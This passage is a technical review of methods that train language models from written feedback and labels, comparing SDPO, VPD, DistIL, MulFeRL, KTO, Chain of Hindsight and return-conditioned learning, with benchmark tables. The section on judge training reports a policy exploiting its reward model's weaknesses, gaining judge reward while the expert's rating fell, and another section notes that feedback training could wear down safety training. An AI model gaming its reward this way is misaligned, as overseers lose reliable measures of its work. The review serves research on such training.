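In SDPO the self-teacher only rescores the first answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model write a second one. The model answers a prompt $x$, reads a comment on its answer and writes a revision $y'$. Training then changes the probability of $y'$ given $x$ alone, in the direction

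$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y') - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts. Imitation learning from language feedback has the same target, but here a failed revision becomes less likely instead of dropping out of the data.

The choice of $b$ affects how much the model learns from good revisions. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and all eight revisions are. GRPO would subtract the revisions' own average, which is 1, so each revision would get an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from them. If $b$ is instead the average of the first attempts, 0.25, each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. This baseline worked better in Song and colleagues' experiments. They also left out the usual correction for the revisions having come from a different prompt. That correction multiplies together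 one probability ratio per token, so it varies widely over a long answer, and training was more stable without it.

The second method uses ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns and adds a loss for predicting the comment, much as critique fine-tuning does. The learner was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion wrote the comments. All figures below are for first attempts, made without any comment. They are percentages except for LitBench, a creative writing test scored out of 10.

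| Test | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Training on revisions | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The column for GRPO with two turns shows that reading comments and practising revision hardly improves the model's first attempts, except on Binary Matrix, so a separate method is needed. The new methods produce very large gains on puzzles and small gains on mathematics.

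Song and colleagues also replaced the comments with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. Training on revisions then worked much worse, so the content of the comments matters. But the comments came from a model about 30 times the size of the learner. Removing them takes away the larger model's knowledge as well as the detail, so the experiment doesn't show how much a learner would gain from detailed comments by a critic no stronger than itself.

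### Learning from what users write next

Chatbot operators already have a huge supply of comments in users' responses to the chatbot's answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies SDPO to these follow-up messages. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The self-teacher rescores the model's reply with the complaint in its prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. Ideally, it then gives a low probability to everything after "YES".

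Most follow-ups aren't feedback. When a user received a draft email and then asked for the product of 27 and 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout the draft, so the unrelated request would barely affect the model. When a user asked for an email to be more formal, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative advantages.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations from a collection filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark scores they report, rising from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and programming prompts. The scores of two Olmo3 models changed little. When trained on 14,000 unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B gained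 only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the difficult prompts, so filtering accounted for much of its improvement.

The student didn't simply copy the answers in these conversations, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Ordinary SFT on the same answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. However, the main comparisons don't include another method that learns from the follow-ups, so they can't show whether self-distillation is the best use of such data.

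The same method can adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, the trained model beat its starting version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the simulated preferences flipped, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Qwen3-8B both wrote the user's messages and judged the results, so the figures mainly show that the update quickly moves the model in the intended direction. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method could equally move a model in a harmful direction, because it doesn't distinguish a user with a reasonable request from one trying to wear down the model's safety training.

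### Two flaws in the self-teacher

Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* that SDPO never trains the self-teacher to read feedback. As the student learns the easy corrections, the feedback adds less and less new information. In their runs, the self-teacher got worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones during training.

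Their method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), alternates between training the teacher and training the student. For the teacher, they define a score that measures how much the feedback raises the probability of an answer:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x, f)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

Training raises this score for answers that passed and lowers it for answers that failed, using the loss $-\log \sigma(s(y^+) - \delta) - \log \sigma(\delta - s(y^-))$, where $\delta$ is a running midpoint between the two groups' scores. DPO doesn't fit here because it compares good and bad answers to the same prompt, and each answer here comes with its own feedback. The student is trained as in SDPO. The same network is both teacher and student, with one teacher update for every five student updates, and training takes 30% to 55% longer than with SDPO.

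On LiveCodeBench, VPD reached 49.6%, SDPO 47.3% and GRPO 45.6%. On four science subjects with Qwen3-8B, VPD averaged 77.2%, SDPO 74.4% and GRPO 73.1%. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, SDPO scored lower than GRPO (66.3% against 69.8%), while VPD reached 74.3%. VPD trains its teacher using the pass-or-fail results that SDPO leaves out of its loss, so the improvement isn't due to text alone.

Li and colleagues also report that the approach fails on difficult mathematics and with base models that had no instruction training. In both cases, SDPO's performance collapsed, while VPD delayed the collapse but still performed worse than GRPO. They suspect that a base model can't interpret the feedback, and that in mathematics an imprecise teacher steers the student away from solutions it would otherwise have found.

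Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, find a different problem, in the loss. They prove that moving a student towards a better teacher can make the student worse. Suppose there are three possible answers with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0:

| | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
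| Student | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.505 |

The teacher is better on average, but it almost never gives the mediocre answer. SDPO's log ratio for that answer is therefore extremely negative, and a small step in the idealised update that Agrawal and colleagues analyse mainly moves probability away from it. About three-quarters of this probability goes to the bad answer, which the student already gives more often than the excellent one, so the average reward falls.

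Their method, DistIL, uses the forward direction, with the loss $-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log \pi_\theta(v)$ at each position. A small step on this loss moves the student's probabilities straight towards the teacher's. In the example, 61% of the probability taken from the mediocre answer goes to the excellent one, and the average reward rises. The name in the paper's title comes from DAgger, an older imitation method in which an expert shows a learner what to do in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

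DistIL also corrects a shortcut in SDPO's gradient, which compares the student and teacher at each position separately. An early token can commit an answer to an approach whose problems appear only much later, but SDPO's gradient doesn't penalize that token for the later disagreement it causes. DistIL adds a term that makes the gradient for each token also depend on disagreement at later tokens.

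In Agrawal and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1% on the science subjects, against 73.0% for SDPO. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2% and SDPO 46.7%. These gains are modest, and scores can vary considerably when a method is rerun. SDPO scored 63.6% on biology in these tests but 56.8% in the original experiments, a large enough difference to put it ahead of GRPO instead of behind.

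SDPO's lead over GRPO on LiveCodeBench also varies across the three papers. It was 7.6 points in the original tests, 6.2 in Agrawal and colleagues' and 1.7 in Li and colleagues'. Most of the variation comes from GRPO, which scored about 41% in the first two and 45.6% in the third, while SDPO stayed between 46.7% and 48.8%. Part of SDPO's original lead may therefore reflect how well each group ran GRPO.

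### Comments only where every attempt fails

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested SDPO on mathematics, training models with several methods on 4,000 problems with comments from GPT-4o. The table gives average accuracy over eight mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 61.2 |
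| SDPO | 38.8 | 61.5 |
| Song and colleagues' comment prediction | 39.1 | 62.8 |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 | 68.4 |

SDPO didn't collapse here, but GPT-4o's comments gave it no real advantage over GRPO, which was trained only on whether answers were correct. The quality of the comments made some difference. SDPO averaged 60.1 when Qwen3-4B-Instruct commented on its own work and 57.9 when a weaker model wrote the comments, both below GRPO.

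MulFeRL did much better with the same commenter, and it uses comments more sparingly. If some of the eight answers to a problem are correct, it applies GRPO without a comment. If all eight fail, GPT-4o summarises what went wrong, and the model tries again with the summary in its context, up to twice. When the new answers are mixed, the model learns from the contrast between them through GRPO. When they are all correct, a loss similar to DPO's contrasts them with the earlier failures. A checker confirms every improvement before the model learns from it, so a poor comment wastes computation but doesn't become a training target. The extra attempts make MulFeRL slower to train than the other reinforcement learning methods in the comparison. Without them, its score on MATH500 fell from 78.7% to 70.8%, the same as GRPO's.

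### Comments that train a judge

All of these methods need feedback on a large number of answers, which is practical when a program or another model supplies it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, consider tasks where only a few experts can judge the work. They use the experts' comments to train a reward model, then train the policy with GRPO, using only the reward model's numerical score.

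In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and a second copy of it served as the reward model. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, acted as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores, with about 100,000 judgements, raised the stories' average score by 39 points out of 100. Ye and Benton measured every other method by how much of this gain it recovered. An untrained Qwen3-8B judge recovered 8% before the story-writing model began to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

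They trained the judge with *context distillation*, which applies the teacher idea to grading. The judge read a story with the expert's comments and wrote its own assessment and score. They discarded assessments that mentioned the comments and trained the judge to write the rest from the story alone. The judge started with 3,000 expert reviews and received another 1,500 after every 500 training steps to keep up with the policy's changing style. This method recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert reviews. It worked equally well whether or not the judge also saw the expert's scores.

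A judge trained only to predict the expert's scores did far worse, even though it had several times as many reviews. Within 200 steps of each update, the policy was gaining reward from the judge while the expert's opinion of the stories declined. Ye and Benton conclude that full written feedback is important. But the score-only judge also produced a number directly, without first writing an assessment, so some of the other judge's robustness may come from reasoning before it grades rather than from what it learned from the expert. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Because their expert was a language model, they also couldn't test how well the judge would learn from the shorter and less consistent comments that people tend to write.

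## Comparisons with reinforcement learning and preference optimisation by other researchers

Most of the comparisons so far come from the developers of the method under test. When other researchers ran the same methods as baselines, the results were usually worse. On fixed data, quality labels and Chain of Hindsight (CoH) lost to DPO. None of the three used fresh samples in those tests, so a lack of them can't explain the loss. Against PPO and GRPO, which sample new answers, fresh samples seem to account for most of the difference. Many of these researchers were promoting their own new method, so their most trustworthy results compare two older methods.

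### Labels and losses on the same data

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on the same human preferences. The data combined Anthropic's HH set, Open Assistant and a third collection called SHP. They compared four existing methods:

- Conditional SFT put a "good" or "bad" token before each answer.
- DPO trained on the pairs directly.
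- SLiC asked for a minimum gap between the log probabilities of the better and worse answers, and added an ordinary SFT term.
- Offline PPO applied PPO's loss to the fixed answers, with a reward of +1 for the preferred answer and -1 for the other.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the answers used as targets in SFT. DPO and offline PPO matched or beat conditional SFT and SLiC at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters or more. At 13 and 30 billion, only the models trained with DPO or offline PPO won at least half of their comparisons. Up to 7 billion, none of the four methods improved much on SFT alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues published these win rates only as a chart, without exact margins.

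Their explanation comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, and a loss usually matters more to them than a gain of the same size. The loss functions of DPO and PPO similarly value an answer relative to a reference point, with diminishing returns. Conditional SFT has no reference point and raises the probability of every training answer given its label.

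Two methods on each side are too few to establish this explanation. SLiC's main loss also has the required structure, and SLiC falls in the other group only because of its added SFT term.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the theory to design their own loss, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). With $g(y)$ as the log probability ratio from the DPO loss, the default version is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good,} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - g(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.} \end{cases}$$

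The reference point $z_0$ is a rough estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Training pushes good answers above it and bad ones below it.

KTO did at least as well as DPO across the same range of sizes. In a separate human evaluation of Mistral 7B models, raters preferred KTO's answers to the SFT targets in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, and DPO's in 62.1%. KTO learns from one "good" or "bad" mark per answer, the same information conditional SFT puts into its token. So the label contained enough information to do well, but conditional SFT used it less effectively.

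#### How far each method moves the policy

A formula in the KTO paper's proofs suggests a simpler reason. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, DPO's ideal policy has the odds

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer $a$. Then 60% of the answers labelled "good" are $a$, so a model conditioned on "good" should give $a$ 60% of the time. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the setting in these experiments, multiplies the odds by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, which makes $a$ about 98% likely. KTO's ideal policy always gives $a$. The target of one round of training on labels is therefore much closer to the starting model than the target of DPO or KTO.

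If each answer's chance of a "good" label stayed the same, ten ideal rounds of conditioning on "good" would also multiply the odds by 58. Repeated rounds with fresh labels can therefore make up for the small effect of a single round. The larger change is an improvement only if the 60% are right.

### Chain of Hindsight as a baseline

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) tested CoH on the HH data with LLaMA-7B, alongside a new ranking method, PRO. The researchers scored the answers with a reward model not used in training. They repeated the tests after adding a third answer to each pair, written by either ChatGPT or Alpaca, an early chat model. The table gives average reward scores. LLaMA without further training scored 38.9.

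| Training | Original pairs | With Alpaca's answers | With ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best answer | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| RLHF | 48.9 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| CoH | 45.0 | 47.2 | 55.6 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

CoH came last in every column, behind even SFT on the best answer, and trailed DPO by 8 to 12 points. On the original harmlessness data, it scored 45.5, while the untrained LLaMA scored 51.2. These results reverse the ranking by Liu and colleagues' human raters, who preferred CoH to RLHF in dialogue, most strongly on harmlessness.

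The different judges may explain part of this. CoH had the highest overlap with the reference answers on the original pairs, so its text was not simply broken. The RLHF model barely improved on SFT here, as in Liu and colleagues' test on summaries, which supports the suspicion that beating an early RLHF baseline proves little. CoH's training may also have hurt its harmlessness score. It trains the model to write the rejected answers, which in that data are often the harmful ones, so an imperfect separation between the labels would make the model's answers more harmful.

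### Written judgements as conditions

In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) tested a design that conditions the model on a written judgement of the answer, which is close to the later feedback-conditional policy (FCP). They compared it with training on revised answers, DPO on pairs of revised and original answers, and their own method, Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT).

For general instructions, the researchers trained on 1,317 examples and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with text-davinci-003's on AlpacaEval. For summaries, they trained on 10,827 examples and measured how much the models' summaries overlapped with reference summaries. Win rates are in percent.

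| Training | Llama 2 13B, win rate | Llama 2 Chat 13B, win rate | Llama 2 13B, summary overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 81.1 | 10.9 |
| Conditioning on the judgement | 10.2 | 36.7 | 35.3 |
| SFT on revised answers | 4.0 | 79.3 | 25.4 |
| DPO on revised and original answers | 3.1 | 83.2 | 10.8 |
| CUT | 61.1 | 90.7 | 39.9 |

Conditioning cut the chat model's win rate by more than half, but this is not strong evidence against the method, because the general-instruction data contained no satisfactory answers. The model only practised writing answers that had drawn criticism, and no method can learn the distribution of praised answers from such data by conditioning alone. The summary data did include good examples, and on that data conditioning more than tripled the base model's score and beat both methods that used revisions.

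CUT runs a flawed answer through the model twice, once with the real criticism in the context and once with invented praise. Tokens that become much more likely under the criticism are probably part of the mistake, so CUT lowers their probability and trains the model to imitate the rest. Like a self-teacher, it uses text to locate the errors in an answer. When Xu and colleagues penalised every token in the flawed answers instead, training failed to converge.

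Xu and colleagues, who invented CUT, also compared it with DPO on answers to 1,000 instructions. CUT's win rates were 37.5 and 23.0 percentage points higher on the two base models, but it had an advantage in its data. The original written judgements contained too much praise to suit CUT, so the researchers asked GPT-4 for new ones, while DPO used the original scores.

### Labels against PPO on mathematics

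Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 2 models on GSM8K with PPO, with quality labels, and with *expert iteration*, which means repeatedly sampling answers and fine-tuning on the correct ones. They were neither proposing a text-based method nor trying to outperform one.

To create the labelled data, they sampled solutions from a model that expert iteration had already improved, then sampled several continuations from each step. They labelled a step "[GOOD]" if at least half of its continuations reached the right answer, and "[BAD]" otherwise. When using the trained model, they supplied "[GOOD]" before every step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 96 attempts.

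| Training | 7B, one attempt | 13B, one attempt | 7B, 96 attempts | 13B, 96 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
| Quality labels | 45 | 51 | 73 | 83 |
| PPO, reward for the final answer | 44 | 51 | 77 | 85 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 80 | 88 |

Training with labels matched PPO when the model had one attempt at each problem, but it relied on better solutions produced by expert iteration. Adding labelled bad steps to those solutions gave a worse model than training on the correct solutions alone. An equal balance of good and bad steps was the worst mixture that Havrilla and colleagues tried, and more good data improved the results. Ideally, the balance would not affect the policy under "[GOOD]", so the model was not separating good data from bad well enough.

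Havrilla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from another observation. When the model generated its own labels, it often wrote "[BAD]", followed it with valid steps and got the right answer. However, the model may have learned the data correctly, because their labelling rule gives "[BAD]" to a valid step on a hard problem if most continuations fail later. The label therefore partly reflects the problem's difficulty.

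### Later tests of self-distillation

The self-teacher methods train on answers sampled from the current model, so a lack of fresh answers can't explain their failures. *Rebellious Student* (2026), which proposes a rival method, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The score fell to zero within 20 steps, and the answers grew far longer than with GRPO. Li and colleagues had also seen SDPO collapse on base models.

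The related method OPSD, whose teacher reads a worked solution, has a similar problem. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared OPSD with GRPO on two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that had already undergone ordinary SFT. A hundred OPSD updates made both models collapse, while a hundred GRPO updates left their accuracy about the same. Applying OPSD after GRPO also caused a sharp decline.

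*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) found that SDPO improved performance on LiveCodeBench only on problems seen in training. The original experiment could not have detected this, because it apparently tested the model on the problems it was trained on.

The paper also measures the cosine similarity between each method's update and the update GRPO would make on held-out problems (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and -1 opposite). On programming, the similarity was 0.12 for GRPO's training updates and -0.17 for SDPO's, so a small step in SDPO's direction would slightly lower the expected reward on new problems. The measure is only a guide to what happens over many steps, because optimisers rescale these directions during real training. For OPSD on mathematics, the similarity was about -0.16 whether the teacher saw the correct solution, a shuffled one or none, which fits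 Qiu and Agarwal's finding that the solution itself contributed little.

### How much comes from fresh samples

An offline text method differs from PPO or GRPO in both the form of the feedback and the source of the answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Research on preference training helps to separate the two effects, because DPO can use the same loss with either a fixed set of answers or new ones generated during training.

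*D2PO* (2024) compared standard DPO with a version that used fresh samples. A reward model trained on the original preferences scored new answers from the current policy, and DPO's loss was then applied to pairs of those answers. The fresh version beat standard DPO in all four settings without any new human judgements. PPO with the same kind of fixed reward model generally did worse than the fresh version, and did worse than standard DPO in two of the four settings. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) also found that repeated DPO beat ordinary DPO on dialogue, but PPO beat both. Fresh samples helped in both papers, but the results differed on whether PPO's loss or DPO's was better.

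A Google DeepMind paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), tested whether better offline data could remove the difference, and found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the data could convincingly explain it. Offline training produced models that were better at picking the preferred answer from a pair but worse at writing answers. This supports the earlier caution about CoH's good score on that kind of test.

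In the earlier results, Quark and the FCP both clearly trailed reinforcement learning when they trained only on the original model's answers, but at least matched it with fresh ones. This suggests, as a rough estimate for text-based methods, that fresh answers can close the whole gap. The estimate is rough because both experiments come from the methods' inventors and the Quark comparison mixes validation and test prompts. Fresh answers also bring extra feedback, since the scorer or commenter has to judge each new batch, so the FCP's online stage had more comments to learn from as well as more relevant ones.

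The comparison between DPO and reward-based tuning also depends on the base model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained models on the HH data after SFT and measured how often they beat the original instruction-tuned model, excluding ties. DPO won 82.0% of comparisons with a Qwen model, against 73.8% for direct training on a reward, but only 54.2% with a Gemma model, against 75.9%. A text-based method with a 70% win rate would therefore do worse than both methods on Qwen but better than DPO on Gemma.

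### What each method costs

The table compares what the methods need during training and in use. "Other models" means models or scorers needed besides the policy itself.

| Method | Signal | Fresh samples? | Other models | Supplied at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional behaviour cloning | Label for each answer | No | None | Top label |
| Quark | Score, turned into a grade | Yes | Scorer, original model | Top grade |
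| CoH | Comparison of answers | No | None | A cue such as "Good:" |
| Imitation from language feedback | Comment and revision | Only the first drafts | Reviser | Prompt only |
| FCP | Written comment | Yes, for most of its gain | Commenter | Positive comment |
| SDPO | Feedback text or a successful answer | Yes | Frozen or slowly changing copy of the policy | Prompt only |
| KTO | "Good" or "bad" for each answer | No | Reference policy | Prompt only |
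| DPO | Preference pairs | No | Reference policy | Prompt only |
| PPO | Score | Yes | Reward model, reference policy, value network | Prompt only |
| GRPO | Score | Yes | Reward model or checker, often a reference policy | Prompt only |

Labels and CoH need the least memory, because training involves only one model. CoH's sequences are longer, but it doesn't necessarily process more text. With a prompt of 200 tokens and two answers of 400 each, CoH reads one sequence of about 1,000 tokens. DPO reads two sequences of 600, and both the policy and the reference policy process them. The longer sequence is a problem mainly when the answers are close to the maximum length that fits in memory.

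KTO weakens one practical argument for labels, that they don't require pairs of answers, because KTO doesn't require pairs either. On Open Assistant, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data, and KTO still had a higher win rate than DPO with all the pairs. Even with up to 90% of the good answers discarded, a Llama model trained with KTO beat its DPO counterpart. KTO needs a reference policy in memory, but a version without one did only slightly worse, averaging 38.8 over six benchmarks compared with 39.9.

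The number of generated answers can be a misleading measure of training time. In Havrilla and colleagues' main experiment, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 answers, and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both methods took about a day, because PPO's memory requirements slowed generation and forced smaller batches.

Self-distillation has a similar trade-off. Robert and Qader report that the original version of OPSD generated one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 tokens each, or up to 125 times as much text. At an equal budget, however, an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter model and a GRPO step took 11.2, because OPSD also runs the teacher.

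Tayal and colleagues argue that reducing feedback to a number increasingly makes sense because language models can supply such judgements on a large scale. But language models can also write comments on a large scale, and in the FCP experiments one call to the reviewer produced both a comment and a score.

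## When the condition misleads: unseen labels, luck and wrong feedback

A model that has learned its labels well can still go wrong if a developer asks for a better result than any in the training data, if an answer gets a good label because of luck, or if the feedback is false. Most of the evidence on unseen labels and luck comes from games and simulated robots, so it is only indirect evidence about language models. Reward-based tuning has a similar weakness, because a policy can exploit errors in its reward model. There is little evidence so far that conditioning on text avoids this problem.

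### Asking for more than the data holds

In the offline reinforcement learning methods that inspired OpenChat, the user sets a target return, the total reward wanted from an episode. Nguyen and colleagues tested targets higher than any return in the data, using three data sets recorded from a simulated two-legged walker. RvS, the plain network conditioned on average future reward, still performed well on two of them. On the third, where most episodes had low returns, its performance fell quickly once the target passed a certain point.

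The Decision Transformer stayed steady on all three. It reads the situation and the target return as separate tokens, so Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it ignores a target it has never seen, which RvS cannot do. To check, they merged the two tokens into one, and the altered model also failed on high targets.

A language model also reads its label as separate tokens, so an unfamiliar label probably has little effect on the answer instead of ruining it. This is an inference from the walker experiments. It is only partly reassuring, because a model that can ignore an unfamiliar label can also ignore a familiar one.

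Nguyen and colleagues' remedy has two parts. *Trajectory weighting* sorts the episodes into 20 bins by return and picks a bin $b$ with probability

$$P(b) \propto \frac{n_b}{n_b + \lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^* - r_b}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $n_b$ is the bin's share of the episodes, $r_b$ its average return and $r^*$ the highest return in the data. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the fraction is close to 1 for every well-filled bin, so poor episodes no longer dominate by sheer number. The exponential then favours high returns. Since $\kappa$ is the gap between the highest return and the 90th percentile, a bin at the 90th percentile gets about 37% of the weight of an equally full bin at the top.

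Weighting helped, but performance still dropped when the target return exceeded the best return in the data. To address this, the second part, a *conservative regulariser*, takes the top 5% of episodes, randomly raises their target returns to at least the highest in the data, and trains the model to produce the same recorded actions. The model should then act as it does in its best examples when asked for a higher return than any in the data.

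Over nine data sets, the two changes together raised RvS's average score from 64.6 to 76.5 and the Decision Transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9, where 100 is an expert's score. More than 60% of the gain for RvS came from two data sets of a simulated running robot, and on one of them the score rose from -0.4 to 40.4. The original RvS experiments had avoided such low scores by tuning the target for each task, which requires trying the policy out. Capping the target at the best return in the data doesn't fully solve the problem either, because on one walker data set RvS did best with a target 20% below that return.

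The theory for text conditions has the same gap. Luo and colleagues derive the ideal feedback-conditional policy (FCP) only for comments that the reference policy's answers to a prompt could receive. If no answer to a hard problem received praise, the model has to infer from other problems what a praised answer would look like. In an extreme case, Xu and colleagues trained a chat model only on criticised answers and then had it write good ones. Quark partly avoids this problem because its labels are relative, so some answers in the data always get the top grade.

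### What a guarantee would need

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when conditioning on a return gives the best policy. With unlimited data, the policy's average return falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\alpha$ is the smallest chance, from any starting situation, that an episode in the data earns the target return, and $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on how often a step's outcome departs from a fixed rule. Each reward must also be subtracted from the target as it arrives. If the environment is deterministic and the best achievable return occurs in the data, conditioning on that return gives an optimal policy.

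A policy conditioned on success can still choose a poor action often if that action is common in the training data. Suppose one action gets a reward of 1 in 90% of attempts but makes up only 10% of the data, while another gets that reward in 10% of attempts and makes up the other 90%. Successes with each action make up 9% of all episodes, so the policy picks the two equally often. Its average reward is 0.5, whereas always choosing the first action would give 0.9. For the same reason, a model trained for one round on quality labels keeps giving poor answers that are common in its data.

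Even in a deterministic environment, training can require an enormous amount of data. In another of their examples, the policy prefers the better first action only when given a target return that occurs in at most one episode in $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is one in ten billion. *Dynamic programming* avoids this by estimating the value of each step from the value of what can follow it, so it needs examples of individual steps instead of whole successful episodes.

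Dynamic programming can also combine parts of different episodes, which researchers call *stitching*. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by moving a point around a walled area. Some recorded paths led up from the starting region without reaching the goal, and others began at the left side and reached it. To solve the task, a method had to follow the beginning of the first kind of path and the end of the second. RvS, which sees only the current position, did almost as well as dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because it takes the whole path so far into account, and no path with that beginning had reached the goal. RvS also failed when the researchers added paths that led the wrong way from the start, because it had succeeded earlier by following the most common direction.

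A language model also conditions on everything written so far. Suppose one answer has a sound opening and a wrong conclusion, and another has a wrong opening and a sound conclusion. If both are labeled "bad", the labels don't encourage the model to combine the two sound halves. A written comment could identify those halves, but the FCP's results with mixed comments showed that a model doesn't necessarily keep the good part and drop the bad one. GRPO also scores whole answers, but it can sample the combination and then reinforce it.

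Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, try to get the benefit of stitching without dynamic programming. Instead of reducing the target with each reward, their method, R²CSL, sets it at every step to the highest return that any recorded episode earned from the current situation onwards. When a point has followed a failed path to a junction, its target can then be the success that other paths achieved from there. The researchers prove that with the exact highest return at each step, this does at least as well as any policy that follows the old rule of reducing the target.

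On the nine data sets of walking, hopping and running, R²CSL scored a total of 601.9. RvS scored between 490.6 and 523.7, depending on which of three fixed targets it used. Picking the best of the three targets for each data set would have raised the RvS total to 587.2, so most of R²CSL's improvement comes from not having to guess the target. On two medium-sized mazes, where stitching should matter most, both methods scored below 1 out of 100.

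### Rewarding luck

A high return in the data may be due to luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a choice among three actions. A safe action always returns 1. A gamble returns 1 half the time and -6 otherwise, for an average of -2.5. A bigger gamble never returns exactly 1. The data comes from a player who chooses at random.

In 300 episodes, the player takes each action about 100 times. The payoff is 1 in all 100 safe episodes and in 50 of the gambles. A model that learns what people do when they earn 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and earns

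$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 \approx -0.17.$$

More data can't help, because the model has learned the correct proportions. The 50 lost gambles carry a different label, so they don't affect what the model does when someone asks for the label 1.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, has three phases:

1. A network sorts episodes into groups. Its training rewards groupings that help predict the player's actions and penalises those that help predict the environment's random responses.
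2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy trains on that average in place of the return each episode happened to earn.

Won and lost gambles should end up in the same group, labelled -2.5, so asking for 1 selects only the safe action. The table gives each method's best average result, and the most any policy can earn is 1. CQL is a dynamic-programming method.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
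|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | -0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, players try to line up four pieces. 20% of the time, the opponent will not play in the rightmost column, and part of the data comes from a player who always plays there. That player wins when the opponent leaves the column open, so the data contains many wins from a poor strategy. The table lists an average of 0.8 for the Decision Transformer, but the accompanying text gives only 0.2, a 60% win rate. ESPER does better under either figure, but it needs a reasonable model of how the environment responds, and its training is sensitive to settings.

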